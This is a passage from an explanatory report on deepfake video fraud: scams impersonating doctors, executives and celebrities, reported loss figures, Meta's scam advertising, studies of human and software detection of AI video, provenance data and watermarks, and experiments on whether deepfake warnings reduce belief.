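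The best time to check an offer is before the first payment. A viewer can look for it on the minister's official website and look up the company in the financial regulator's register, without using any link or phone number from the advertisement. A payment company can also step in later. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase blocked $4.7 million in transfers that a deepfake of Musk in a YouTube livestream had persuaded customers to approve, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *Coinbase Blocks $4.7 Million in Transfers to Elon Musk Deepfake Scam*. A bank could likewise have questioned any of the 30 payments made by the businessman in Kozhikode.

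### Impersonated and invented doctors

Full Fact's *Revealed*, an investigation by a British fact-checking charity, found that a series of accounts were using deepfakes of real doctors and academics to sell health products. One of the academics was David Taylor-Robinson, a University of Liverpool professor who specialises in children's health. The Independent reported that in 2025 he appeared to be giving advice on TikTok about the menopause, including "thermometer leg", a supposed symptom in which women who get too hot at night stick out a leg. Someone had altered footage of his talk at a 2017 public health conference and his appearance at a parliamentary hearing in May 2025. The videos directed viewers to Wellness Nest, an American supplements company.

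One of the videos had more than 365,000 views (Particle News, *Factcheckers uncover deepfake doctors driving supplement sales across social platforms*), but that figure doesn't show how many people bought supplements, how much they spent or whether anyone's health suffered. Other targets included Duncan Selbie, the former head of Public Health England, and the late broadcaster Michael Mosley. One expert said it took six weeks and several complaints to get the videos removed (Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory, 2025). TikTok blamed a moderation error for the delay (Aesthetics Journal, *HCPs impersonated in AI-generated wellness ads*). Wellness Nest told Full Fact that the videos had no connection with its business and that it does not use AI content.

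These videos exploit doctors' authority and, when the doctor is well known, viewers' familiarity with them. Baydili and colleagues distinguish between impersonating a real doctor, which uses an existing reputation, and inventing one, which creates the appearance of expertise. A real doctor can publicly deny the endorsement. For example, the hosts of the podcast "Talking With Docs" warned their followers about deepfakes in January 2026, according to Science Feedback. An invented doctor can't issue a denial, but viewers can search for the name in a medical register.

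Even when a video shows a real doctor's own words, the medical claim still needs checking, because real doctors can be wrong. Science Feedback found a man in surgical scrubs on TikTok claiming that raw cacao and beetroot could "unclog your arteries", a claim that lacks good evidence whoever makes it. It is safest to ask a pharmacist or one's own doctor before buying the product, and above all before stopping a prescribed medicine.

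It is unknown how much these videos harm people's health. A viewer might waste money on a supplement, take something unsuitable or put off seeing a doctor about a serious symptom. Baydili and colleagues found no direct evidence of how often false AI health advice leads to delayed treatment, misused medicines, hospital admissions or deaths. Most of the studies they reviewed tested the accuracy or credibility of AI-generated information and did not follow patients. The lack of evidence isn't very reassuring, because a hospital that diagnoses a cancer late is unlikely to record which videos the patient had watched.

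### Synthetic customers and influencers

A fake customer persuades through similarity and social proof. Viewers may discount a company's claims about its own product but listen to someone their own age who also has a bad knee. Ten fake customers can also pass for ten independent ones, even if one person made all the videos.

It is unclear how common this is. Baydili and colleagues describe a study in which language models wrote fake patient and clinician testimonials, but they point out that this text doesn't show how many fake patients appear in videos. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* that the state's lawsuit cites over 2,000 versions of a single advertisement, which claimed that Alzheimer's disease could be reversed within 45 days. Stanciuc doesn't say whether AI made them. At CogenPVG's cost per video, 2,000 AI videos would cost about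 $4,400.

Using a synthetic person to sell something is not necessarily fraud. Suppose a company sells a real blender:

| Advertisement | What is false |
|---|---|
| An invented presenter accurately describes the blender, with no AI label | Nothing about the blender, though viewers may think the presenter is real |
| An invented "customer" says she has used it every day for five years | The experience, since nobody had it |
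| An invented "customer" praises a blender that the seller never sends | The experience and the offer itself |

The first advertisement resembles one with a hired actor, and it is lawful wherever no rule requires a label. The second is deceptive even if the blender is excellent, because viewers treat the five years as evidence. The third is fraud. American rules in force since October 2024 ban testimonials from customers who don't exist, so an advertisement like the second can be illegal even if it doesn't defraud buyers of their money. A synthetic influencer who says a cream cleared her skin is deceptive in the same way, because she doesn't exist and can't have used it.

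Viewers often can't tell from the video which kind of advertisement they are watching. Before paying, they can ignore testimonials from people they can't trace and look for independent tests, a verifiable business address and a way to get their money back.

### Impersonation on video calls

In the best-known case, in early 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the engineering company Arup sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee had been suspicious of the original message, but stopped doubting it after seeing familiar faces on the call.

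Later cases involve larger sums. In November 2026, American authorities charged three people over a $129 million fraud that used deepfake voices and video of company executives and lawyers (Woollacott, 2026, *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*). The alleged victims include companies, hospitals and banks, according to *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (Information Age, 2026), which gives the sum in Australian dollars. A fake executive appears to have authority over the employee, and a fake lawyer can make secrecy and haste seem normal.

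A North Korean operation called FaceStealer used familiar faces to steal over $400 million in cryptocurrency in 18 months, according to CyberSec24's *FBI Seizes Deepfake Video-Call Crypto Theft Network* (2026). The attackers hijacked people's accounts and used them to invite the owners' contacts to online meetings. Victims saw either a deepfake of a prominent person in the industry or old webcam footage of someone they knew. After a few seconds, a fake warning about a sound problem appeared, with a link to a supposed fix that installed malicious software. Some of the calls used ordinary recordings, so the $400 million doesn't measure losses to deepfakes alone.

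Scammers can also use video calls to support a fake relationship. *Deepfake Crypto Scams* (Stone, 2026) describes a Hong Kong ring whose scam began with a text message from a woman who claimed to have the wrong number. Victims later saw her AI-generated face on video calls and put money into a fake trading platform. Police, who broke up the ring in October 2024, said it had taken more than $46 million.

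Stone recommends checking a request through a channel the scammer doesn't control. In the FaceStealer case, replying to the invitation would have been useless because the attackers were reading the contact's messages, but phoning the contact on a known number would probably have exposed them. A company can also require a second employee to make a separate call before approving a large transfer, though this works only if the rule applies to the chief executive too.

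### What the loss figures count

In its report for 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. The table compares reported losses to several types of crime.

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | All losses | AI-related share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
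| Business email compromise | 135 | $30 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Technical support fraud | 574 | $19 million | $2.13 billion | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7 million | $798 million | 0.9% |
| All internet crime | 22,364 | $893 million | $20.88 billion | 4.3% |

Business email compromise means tricking a company into sending money by posing as someone it trusts, such as its chief executive.

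None of these figures is for AI video alone. The AI category also includes cloned voices, fake profiles and messages written by chatbots. It depends on people mentioning AI when they complain, so it misses victims who never realised that a video was fake, and the FBI thinks there are many of them. It may also include people who lost money to a fake "AI trading robot" that involved no AI. Losses to AI video could therefore be higher or lower than $893 million.

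AI fraud does not seem to hit older people much harder than other internet crime does. People aged 60 and over reported 39% of AI-related losses and 37% of all losses.

Many victims never report the crime. Including unreported losses, the Consumer Federation of America estimates that online scams and crimes cost Americans $148.2 billion in 2025, of which $6.3 billion came from AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about seven times the FBI's. The federation seems to have multiplied all reported losses by the same factor, so its AI estimate has the same problems as the FBI's and also relies on the assumption that victims of AI fraud are as likely as other victims to report it.

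### How advertising systems spread scams

Fraudsters can buy advertisements on social media to get their videos seen. Meta has attracted the most criticism for selling them, partly because Reuters obtained its internal documents. In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It estimated that it showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, an average of up to five for each of the more than three billion people who use its apps daily. These figures include advertisements that don't use AI or video.

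Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said it included many legitimate advertisements and that the true figure was lower, but declined to give it.

Meta's software estimates the probability that an advertiser is a fraud, and it banned advertisers only at 95% or more. If the estimates are accurate, this threshold treats wrongly banning one honest business as being as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters in place:

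0.95 / 0.05 = 19.

At a threshold of 80%, the ratio would be 4. Below the threshold, Meta charged suspected fraudsters more to win auctions for advertising space. Stone said tests of this policy showed fewer reports of scams and slightly lower advertising revenue. But higher prices mainly drive out the scams that earn least per viewer, which may not be the most damaging. Meta also earns more from each suspicious advertisement it does show.

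The Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz showed how weak Meta's approval process for advertisements could be. In November 2025 he placed advertisements promising a return of 10% a week, which would turn $100 into about $14,200 in a year. They reached more than 20,000 people and brought in dozens of enquiries. Meta's systems offered to improve the advertisements with AI. Horwitz had used agencies from Meta's partner directory, which Meta deleted after Reuters asked about it.

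According to the documents, users who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them, because the system tries to match advertisements to their interests. *Meta steered crypto scam victims toward fake recovery ads* (Richards, 2026) describes a lawsuit by Sean Evans over the loss of $800,000 in life savings. Evans claims that Meta then showed victims advertisements for fake services that promised to recover their money. In *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), California's Santa Clara County alleges that Meta's AI tools optimise scam advertisements and that the company steers them towards the most vulnerable users. Rhode Island, which sued in October 2026, also accuses Meta of helping to create some of the advertisements. The courts have not yet ruled on these claims. When Meta's software automatically offers to improve a scam advertisement, it has failed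 to recognise the scam, but this does not show that anyone at Meta knew about it.

Removing advertisements has limited value if the advertiser can come back. Rhode Island says banned advertisers need only a new email address or phone number to return. In another case, Meta has argued that its terms of service don't promise "the impossible task" of shielding users from all misleading content (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026). Meta also says it removed over 159 million scam advertisements in a year, 92% of them before anyone reported them (askhoma, *Meta Is Sued Over Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram*). That percentage covers only the advertisements Meta caught, so it doesn't show how many it missed. It also doesn't show how many people saw an advertisement before it was removed, which matters more to potential victims.

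## Can people, software or embedded marks identify AI video?

People who look closely for AI video do somewhat better than guessing. Detection software can do much better in lab tests, but it often fails on new generators and on videos reposted several times. Embedded marks are more reliable where they exist, but a forger can choose a generator that doesn't add them.

### How well people do

*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 973 American adults in November 2025. Each person watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them real and half generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. On average, participants classified 62.5% of the clips correctly, or about 11 of the 18, compared with the 9 expected from guessing.

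An overall accuracy figure can hide a bias towards one answer. If half the clips are AI-generated, someone who always answers "real" scores 50% by getting every genuine clip right and every AI clip wrong. Many earlier studies found that people lean towards "real". Xue and colleagues found almost no bias, with participants recognising 63% of the real clips and 62% of the AI clips.

In *Synthetic Realities* (2025), Sarfraz, Karim and Kim showed 87 people 18 real and 18 AI clips. Viewers correctly identified 60% of the clips overall, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from text. They did best (79%) with still pictures that another model, LTX Video, had animated. Each technique used a different model, so the models may explain this difference better than the techniques do. Viewers answered "AI" for 36% of the real clips and about 57% of the AI clips. That is less than half of all answers,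 so the figures don't support Sarfraz and colleagues' conclusion that viewers tend to suspect AI overall. Nature scenes were the only type for which viewers called more than half of the real clips AI.

Crisis footage is a harder test. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave nine generators the first frame of real videos of wars, disasters and other emergencies, as a forger might do with a news photograph. Twenty reviewers then labelled clips as real, generated or uncertain. They recognised 76% of the clips from the generator that was easiest to detect, but only 45% from Kling and 41% from Seedance 2.0. Even 41% is better than guessing, because the reviewers labelled only 23% of the real clips as generated.

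*Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists on 22 clips, compressed to imitate videos on social media. Participants were right 54.7% of the time, about the same as if they had answered "AI" every time, since 12 of the clips were AI-generated. The specialists did no better than the students, though 13 people are too few for a firm comparison.

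| Test | Type of video | Real clips recognised | AI clips recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | Everyday scenes | 63% | 62% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Film, history and nature | 64% | 57% |
| Liang and colleagues | Crises | 72% | 60% |
| Liu and colleagues | Mixed, heavily compressed | 67% | 45% |

All four tests used silent clips, so people couldn't listen for an unnatural voice. They also had little chance to use what they knew about a speaker. In the experiment by Groh and colleagues, people who could see and hear well-known politicians were right 86% of the time.

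An older result looks much worse than these. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, showed British participants five clips of the actor Tom Cruise and warned them that at least one was a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked out the one deepfake and nothing else. But to do so, a participant had to judge all five clips correctly. Someone who is right about each clip 74% of the time, independently of the others, would manage this with a probability of

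0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22.

The result could therefore reflect better accuracy per clip than in the recent tests. It also covers only one face swap, made before current generators existed.

Among people in that study who received no warning, 32.9% of those who saw the deepfake noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of those who saw only real clips. People scrolling through a feed may therefore do worse than participants who know to look for fakes. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) reports that people gathered information more actively with their eyes when they had to detect AI.

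### Overconfidence

Participants in the study by Xue and colleagues expected, on average, to classify 62% of the clips correctly, almost exactly what they achieved. But the weakest quarter expected 59% and achieved 45%, while the strongest quarter expected 64% and achieved 82%. Some of this gap is luck, since chance alone would give scores on an 18-clip test a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and the actual figure was 14.

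On average, participants also placed themselves at the 63rd percentile of American adults, about 13 points above their average percentile within the study. This gap may exaggerate their overconfidence, because people who take online studies could be better at the task than the average American adult.

Overconfidence about individual clips may matter more for the spread of fakes. People who were more certain than their accuracy justified were more willing to share clips they thought were real and less willing to share clips they thought were AI-generated. This is a correlation, so teaching people to be less certain might not change what they share.

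### What detectors measure

Detection software scores how likely a video is to be AI-generated. Most detectors are trained on real and AI-generated videos, but they use different kinds of evidence.

The most obvious signs of AI video are visual artefacts, such as a sixth finger or a shadow that points the wrong way. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) asked people about similar cues, including uneven skin tone and unnatural reflections. Newer generators make fewer visible mistakes, so many detectors examine detail too fine for viewers to notice. When a decoder turns a compressed latent into pixels, it can leave faint patterns in smooth areas such as sky. Software can isolate a frame's fine patterns and compare them with those in camera footage.

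Researchers call the traces typical of a generator or family of generators its fingerprint. Wan's decoder, for example, turns each latent frame into four video frames, and decoding can leave traces that change over time. *VAE Rhythm* (2026) describes a detector that looks for these traces. Another method passes a frame through an autoencoder and measures how much the frame changes. A frame from a similar decoder usually changes less than one from a camera.

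Other detectors measure motion. One, D3, converts each frame into a list of numbers, then calculates how the rate of change between frames varies, much as acceleration measures changes in speed. Such methods can find movement that is unusually smooth or irregular, even if each frame looks fine on its own.

Software can check whether a speaker's lips match the sound. The lips have to close for "b", "p" and "m", so a mouth that stays open throughout "problem" suggests that somebody has changed the speech or the face. But a genuine film with dubbed speech also fails this test, and generators that produce sound and picture together leave fewer mismatches.

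Some detectors look for a pulse. Each heartbeat slightly changes the amount of blood in the skin, and so the skin's colour. Software can average the colour of the cheeks and forehead in every frame and check whether it changes in a regular rhythm. The signal is so weak that compression, movement or make-up can hide it. A face swap based on real footage may also keep some of the pulse of the person who was filmed, so finding a pulse doesn't prove that the face is genuine.

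Vision-language models, which process pictures and text, can also flag events that don't make sense, such as a cup that disappears behind a hand and never comes back. A person can then check the model's explanation, which may sound convincing even when it is wrong.

### New generators and repeated compression

Researchers often measure detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen AI video gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%.

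Liu and colleagues used it to separate two reasons why detectors fail. They first tested detectors on AIGVDBench, a benchmark from *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026), then on uncompressed videos in their own benchmark, which uses newer generators and different subjects. Finally, they repeatedly re-encoded those videos with settings based on real uploads to TikTok, WhatsApp and four other platforms.

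| Detector | Main evidence | AUC on AIGVDBench | AUC on newer videos | AUC after repeated re-encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveRep | Fine detail | 98% | 93% | About 52% |
| Skyra-RL | Content, judged by a vision-language model | 74% | 63% | About 57% |
| D3 | Motion | About 69% | About 69% | About 69% |

WaveRep performed well on the newer videos but became almost useless after five rounds of re-encoding. Video compression saves space by discarding fine detail that viewers hardly notice, including the traces WaveRep relies on. Skyra-RL's performance fell more when the generators and subjects changed. A detector that has learned the faults of older generators may find few of them in a new generator's output.

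AUC can also make a detector look more useful than it is. When Liu and colleagues allowed only 1% false alarms, D3 caught 1.3% of the fakes, little better than flagging videos at random. WaveRep caught 14%, the most of any of the 18 detectors.

These conditions were harsh because 60% of the videos in the full benchmark had been re-encoded at least five times. After a single re-encoding, the detector in *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) still had an average AUC above 92%. *VAE Rhythm*'s detector averaged 83% on seven newer generators. A platform that checks a video at first upload therefore has a better chance of identifying it as AI-generated than a journalist who receives a copy that has been re-encoded several times.

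Liang and colleagues also found that detectors performed much worse on crisis videos. Seven detectors with published AUCs of 68% to 99% averaged only 44% to 57%, depending on the generator. An AUC below 50% means that a detector tends to score real videos as more likely to be fake than actual fakes. Specially trained vision-language detectors caught 46% of fakes, but only 1.4% after the researchers simulated how people share videos on social media.

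Some high scores in earlier tests came from shortcuts. If a collection stores its real videos in one file format and its AI videos in another, a detector can learn to recognise the format. AIGVDBench converts all its videos to the same format for this reason. Liang and colleagues found another shortcut in two versions of the detector Skyra, which receive a time label with each frame. When they replaced the times with frame numbers, Skyra's accuracy, averaged over real and AI videos, fell from about 75% to about 55%. The images had not changed, so much of Skyra's apparent skill came from the labels.

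Ordinary camera faults can cause false alarms too. In Liu and colleagues' tests, D3's false-alarm rate rose by 39 percentage points when real videos contained faults such as autofocus drifting in and out or grain from poor light. Vision-language detectors missed more fakes when the scenes showed war, crime or disaster. Real footage of an explosion, for example, is often blurred and chaotic, so a fake with the same flaws looks plausible.

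General-purpose chatbots are a poor substitute for these tools. NewsGuard gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok Sora videos without the visible watermark, and they failed to recognise 78% to 95% of them as AI-generated, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Fail to Detect AI-Generated Videos, Enabling Misinformation Spread* (2026). ChatGPT's answers included a statement that it couldn't do the task in only 2.5% of tests, Gemini's in 10% and Grok's in 13%.

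### False alarms among a million uploads

Even a very good detector can produce more false alarms than correct detections if fakes are rare. Suppose 2% of 1,000,000 uploaded videos are deceptive fakes, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other videos. These numbers are invented, and this detector is much better than those in the two benchmarks.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
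|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive fakes | 19,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Other videos | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
| All videos | 68,000 | 932,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 19,000 of the 68,000 flags are correct, or 28%. The detector makes few mistakes per video, but it has 49 times as many opportunities to flag an innocent video as to catch a fake. Lewis and colleagues apply the same reasoning, known as Bayes' theorem, to human viewers. If *p* is the share of fakes, *s* the share of fakes the detector catches and *f* the share of other videos it wrongly flags, then

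share of flags that are correct = *sp* / [*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)].

A stricter threshold doesn't necessarily help. WaveRep caught 14% of fakes with a 1% false-alarm rate. At those rates, only about 22% of flags would be correct, and the detector would miss more than 17,000 fakes.

The same software is more useful to a fact-checker who looks only at suspicious videos. If 20% of those are fake, 83% of the invented detector's flags would be correct. A platform could similarly use flags to decide which videos human reviewers should check first, instead of automatically removing every flagged video.

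The example also assumes that the detector can recognise deception. Real detectors look for signs of AI, so one could correctly flag Coca-Cola's Christmas advertisement as synthetic even though nobody needed to investigate it.

### Signed provenance data

A company can record a video's origin when it makes the file, instead of looking for traces afterwards. The main standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which lists hundreds of members, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Sony and the Associated Press. The standard's provenance data is also called Content Credentials.

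When a generator finishes a video, its software writes a record of which tool made the file and whether it used AI. It also calculates a hash, a short code that will almost certainly change if anyone edits the file. The company then signs the record and the hash with a secret digital key. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed entry, so the file carries a history of its edits.

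To verify the video, software recalculates the hash and compares it with the signed one. It also uses a public key to check that the signature is valid and belongs to the named company. The Washington Post examined a video it had made with Sora and found the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI" in the video's data, according to the AI Incident Database.

Cameras can sign their recordings too, which may help people defend genuine footage against claims that it is fake. But the signature shows only who signed the file and whether it has changed since, so footage of a staged scene can also have a valid signature.

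Provenance data accompanies the picture but isn't part of it, so it can get lost when people copy or process the file. The Decoder found that the credentials on Sora's videos were fragile. A video without provenance data could therefore be AI-generated or an ordinary recording from a phone that never added any.

### Watermarks

An invisible watermark is part of the picture or sound itself. Google's SynthID slightly changes pixels or audio frequencies in ways that people can't perceive but matching software can read. Developers typically train one network to add the pattern and another to recognise it after common changes to the file. According to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026), the mark is meant to survive cropping, compression and filters.

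Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone in October 2026, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Users upload a file, and the website reports whether it detects a watermark. For video and audio, it also shows which segments have the watermark, which helps when only a few seconds of a long speech are synthetic. According to Rijo (2026) in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, the site recognises watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists Apple as the next partner.

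A positive SynthID result means someone probably made or edited the file with AI. It doesn't distinguish an invented scene from a genuine one that an editor brightened with an AI tool, so a politician could misuse the result to dismiss real footage. A negative result is weaker evidence, because the video may come from a generator that doesn't use SynthID or the watermark may be too damaged to read.

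The best accuracy figure is for images, and results for video may differ. In Google DeepMind's own tests, one version of SynthID recognised 99.72% of watermarked images after the most difficult changes tested, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The next best method recognised 83.37%.

Suppose a video watermark were equally accurate, and the 20,000 deceptive fakes were the only AI videos among the million uploads. If every fake carried the watermark, the software would flag 19,944 of them and 980 other videos, so 95% of the flags would be correct. If only a quarter carried it, 83% of the flags would still be correct, but the software would miss about 15,000 fakes. A good watermark therefore leads to few false accusations even when hardly anyone uses it, but the software can reliably catch only the fakes that carry it.

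Forgers have good reason to avoid marks that identify their videos as AI-generated. Marks can be lost by accident or removed deliberately. People who run open-weight models themselves need not add any, and these models include some of the best generators. Liu and colleagues suggest building a signature into the generation process so that removing it would spoil the picture. Developers would still have to include the signature, and forgers could keep using older models without it.

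According to InfoQ (2026), OpenAI uses both C2PA provenance data and SynthID watermarks because the provenance data can describe a file's history in detail, while the watermark is more likely to survive when people share the file.

Several companies also have their own systems, and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) tried or reviewed tools that appeared by summer 2026. Meta's detector checks for Meta's watermark, and ByteDance's checks for marks from products such as TikTok and CapCut, so a journalist with a video of unknown origin may need to try several websites. In July, Reuters found that Meta's tool missed some of Meta's own AI images after a common edit. Nvidia offers broadcasters a detector that doesn't depend on marks, but the EBU had mixed results with the demonstration version.

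### Whether platforms show the marks

Most people never upload a video to a detection website, so marks reach them mainly through labels on social media. For a label to appear, the generator must add a mark, the mark must survive, and the platform must read it and then show the result. If each of these four steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, viewers would see a label on only

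0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

of AI videos.

In 2025, The Washington Post posted a video made with Sora to eight platforms to test whether they would tell viewers it was AI-generated. Only YouTube did, and it put the notice where few people would see it, according to *Platform Transparency Falters*. The test used a single clip, so it shows that labelling systems can fail but not how often.

For a larger audit in 2025, the news site Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. TikTok labelled videos from its built-in tool but no other AI videos.

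In a second audit, Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About 33% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram did better than in the first audit. Part of the problem was that Meta didn't seem to add Content Credentials to files from its own AI website, although the company sits on C2PA's steering committee. Results also depended on the device used for uploading. Both audits mixed images with video. They also used well-known generators that should add marks, so the platforms probably label a smaller share of the AI content that deceptive users post.

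Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped develop the C2PA standard, told Indicator that many platforms read the embedded data but sometimes use it only internally. A missing label therefore doesn't mean that the platform found nothing. Laws in several places now require marks or labels, but a label may not change what viewers think.

### Origin and truth

All these methods try to establish where a video came from, not whether its message is true. An avatar can give accurate vaccine advice, and a genuine, signed film can have a false caption.

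A politician could have taken money illegally even if software correctly identifies her video confession as fake. To find out, people need other evidence, such as witnesses and bank records.

The original recording can be more useful than a detector's score. In the Mica Gonzales case, viewers could learn from the recording what she had really been talking about, whereas they would have learned from a score of 95% only that the confession was probably synthetic.

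## Does telling viewers that a video is AI-generated reduce its effect?

A warning that a particular video is fake usually weakens its effect without removing it. A plain "AI-generated" label has less effect. It makes people somewhat more doubtful about false claims, but in most experiments it has hardly changed how much an argument persuades them. Labels also affect how people judge unlabeled posts.

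### The continued influence effect

The continued influence effect is the tendency of information to keep affecting people's judgement after they learn that it is false. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* describes the standard test. People read a series of reports about an event such as a warehouse fire. One report blames carelessly stored flammable liquids, and a later one withdraws that explanation. When researchers ask what could have caused the explosions, many people still mention the liquids. People who saw the correction rely on the false cause less than those who didn't, but more than people who never read about the liquids. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, the effect occurs even in people who remember the correction.

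One explanation is that a correction removes part of an account without replacing it. Once the liquids are ruled out, the fire has no known cause, and people may prefer a doubtful cause to none. A warning shown before a deepfake might work better than a later correction, because viewers would know the video is fake before they form a belief.

### Warnings before a fake confession

Clark and Lewandowsky tested this in three preregistered experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. The first two used the video of the invented official, John Carter, admitting to a bribe. The specific warning told viewers that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video" and explained what a deepfake is. Viewers then rated Carter's guilt from −3 to +3, with the midpoint labelled "impossible to say", the sensible answer for someone with no evidence.

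In the second experiment, average guilt was −0.29 in the control group, whose video had the confession drowned out, 2.14 after the deepfake without a warning, and 0.62 after the deepfake with the specific warning. The share of the effect that the warning removed is therefore

(2.14 − 0.62) / (2.14 − (−0.29)) = 1.52 / 2.43 ≈ 63%.

This percentage is imprecise because the three groups had only 48, 37 and 34 people. Warned viewers still differed from the control group by 0.91 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.6. Even if the total effect were exactly 2.43 points, the warning could have removed anywhere from a third to nine-tenths of it.

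The other experiments had similar results. In the first, warned viewers averaged 0.87 and the control group averaged −0.40. In the third, an invented vegan influencer confessed that someone had seen her eating a burger. The researchers made the deepfake with a model trained on one three-minute recording of an actor. Warned viewers of the deepfake averaged 1.04, while people who saw the real film without a warning averaged 2.00. Across the three experiments, 47% to 56% of warned viewers judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

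Distrust of the warning can't fully explain this. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned viewers agreed that the video was a deepfake, and 28 of those 52 still relied on it to conclude that Carter was guilty. Some of them may have been only mildly convinced that it was fake, though, since the researchers counted "maybe yes" as agreement.

Clark and Lewandowsky also raise a problem with their own design, which they call "nested fiction". Carter is a fictional official in a fictional deepfake, so some participants may have treated the confession as part of the story, just as someone watching a thriller doesn't call the murderer innocent because the film is made up. Participants' written explanations give no sign of this, but the experiments can't rule it out. Viewers would have no such reason to play along if the deepfake showed a real politician, so the warning might remove more of the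 effect.

### Warnings before a fake accusation

In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) used much larger samples and a deepfake in which the speaker accuses somebody else. Clark and Lewandowsky co-wrote the paper, so it is not a fully independent check.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people in Britain read about an invented hit-and-run crash. The control group saw nothing more. Everyone else watched an AI-generated podcast clip in which a woman said she had recognised the driver as Christian Whittaker, a local politician. About half of these viewers were first told, in a notice shown for at least five seconds, that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false".

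The notice lowered guilt scores by about 0.76 standard deviations (converted from the published test statistics), but warned viewers still thought Whittaker guiltier than the control group did. The researchers also gave the witness either a British or an Indian accent. Viewers found the Indian accent more believable, perhaps because they noticed the faults of a synthetic voice more easily in an accent they knew well. The researchers had expected prejudice to make the Indian accent less believable.

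In the second experiment, with another 1,250 people, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected family doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. The test statistics imply that the warning lowered guilt ratings by about 0.73 standard deviations for the doctor but only 0.27 for the socialite. The socialite had persuaded people less even without the warning, so there was less influence for it to reduce. Together, the warning and the bad reputation cut the video's effect by only about half.

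The witness's reputation still influenced warned viewers, even though making the invented witness a doctor doesn't make a fabricated accusation better evidence. This may be partly reasonable, because the notice only called the content "likely" to be false, and a viewer who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the clip is genuine has some reason to suspect Whittaker. Viewers may also have kept relying on the accusation because the story offered no other suspect. If so, a warning might work better when it includes the true account, such as the name of the real driver, but the experiment didn't test this.

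### Specific and general warnings

A platform that can't tell which videos are fake might prefer to warn people about deepfakes in general. In their second experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky also tested a general warning, which asked viewers to "be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". The table shows average guilt ratings, with the control group at −0.29.

| Warning | After the deepfake | After the real film |
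|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The general warning reduced the deepfake's influence about as much as the specific warning did, but it also made people less willing to accept a genuine confession. It had both effects without convincing them that either video was fake. They seem to have become less sure how to judge any video.

The general warning lowered ratings twice as much for the deepfake as for the real film, but the difference could easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that the warning helped people tell the two apart. Ternovski and colleagues, who had far more participants, found that a general warning raised suspicion of both real and fake videos without improving detection. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings.

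Specific warnings are dangerous when they are wrong. People who saw the real film with a notice falsely calling it a deepfake rated Carter's guilt at 1.29, almost a point lower than people who saw it without a notice. A corrupt official could therefore benefit if a platform's detector wrongly flagged a genuine recording as a deepfake, much as politicians can benefit from calling genuine recordings fake themselves.

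Lewis and colleagues concluded that warnings don't help people spot the faults in a video, so a warning works only if viewers trust whoever issued it. Many seem to rely more on what they see in the video. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, 28 people who had seen the specific warning agreed that the video was a deepfake. Twenty of them mentioned something about the video itself, such as a visual defect, and 12 mentioned the warning. As generators improve and defects become rarer, the same warning may convince fewer people.

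### "Made with AI" and "misleading"

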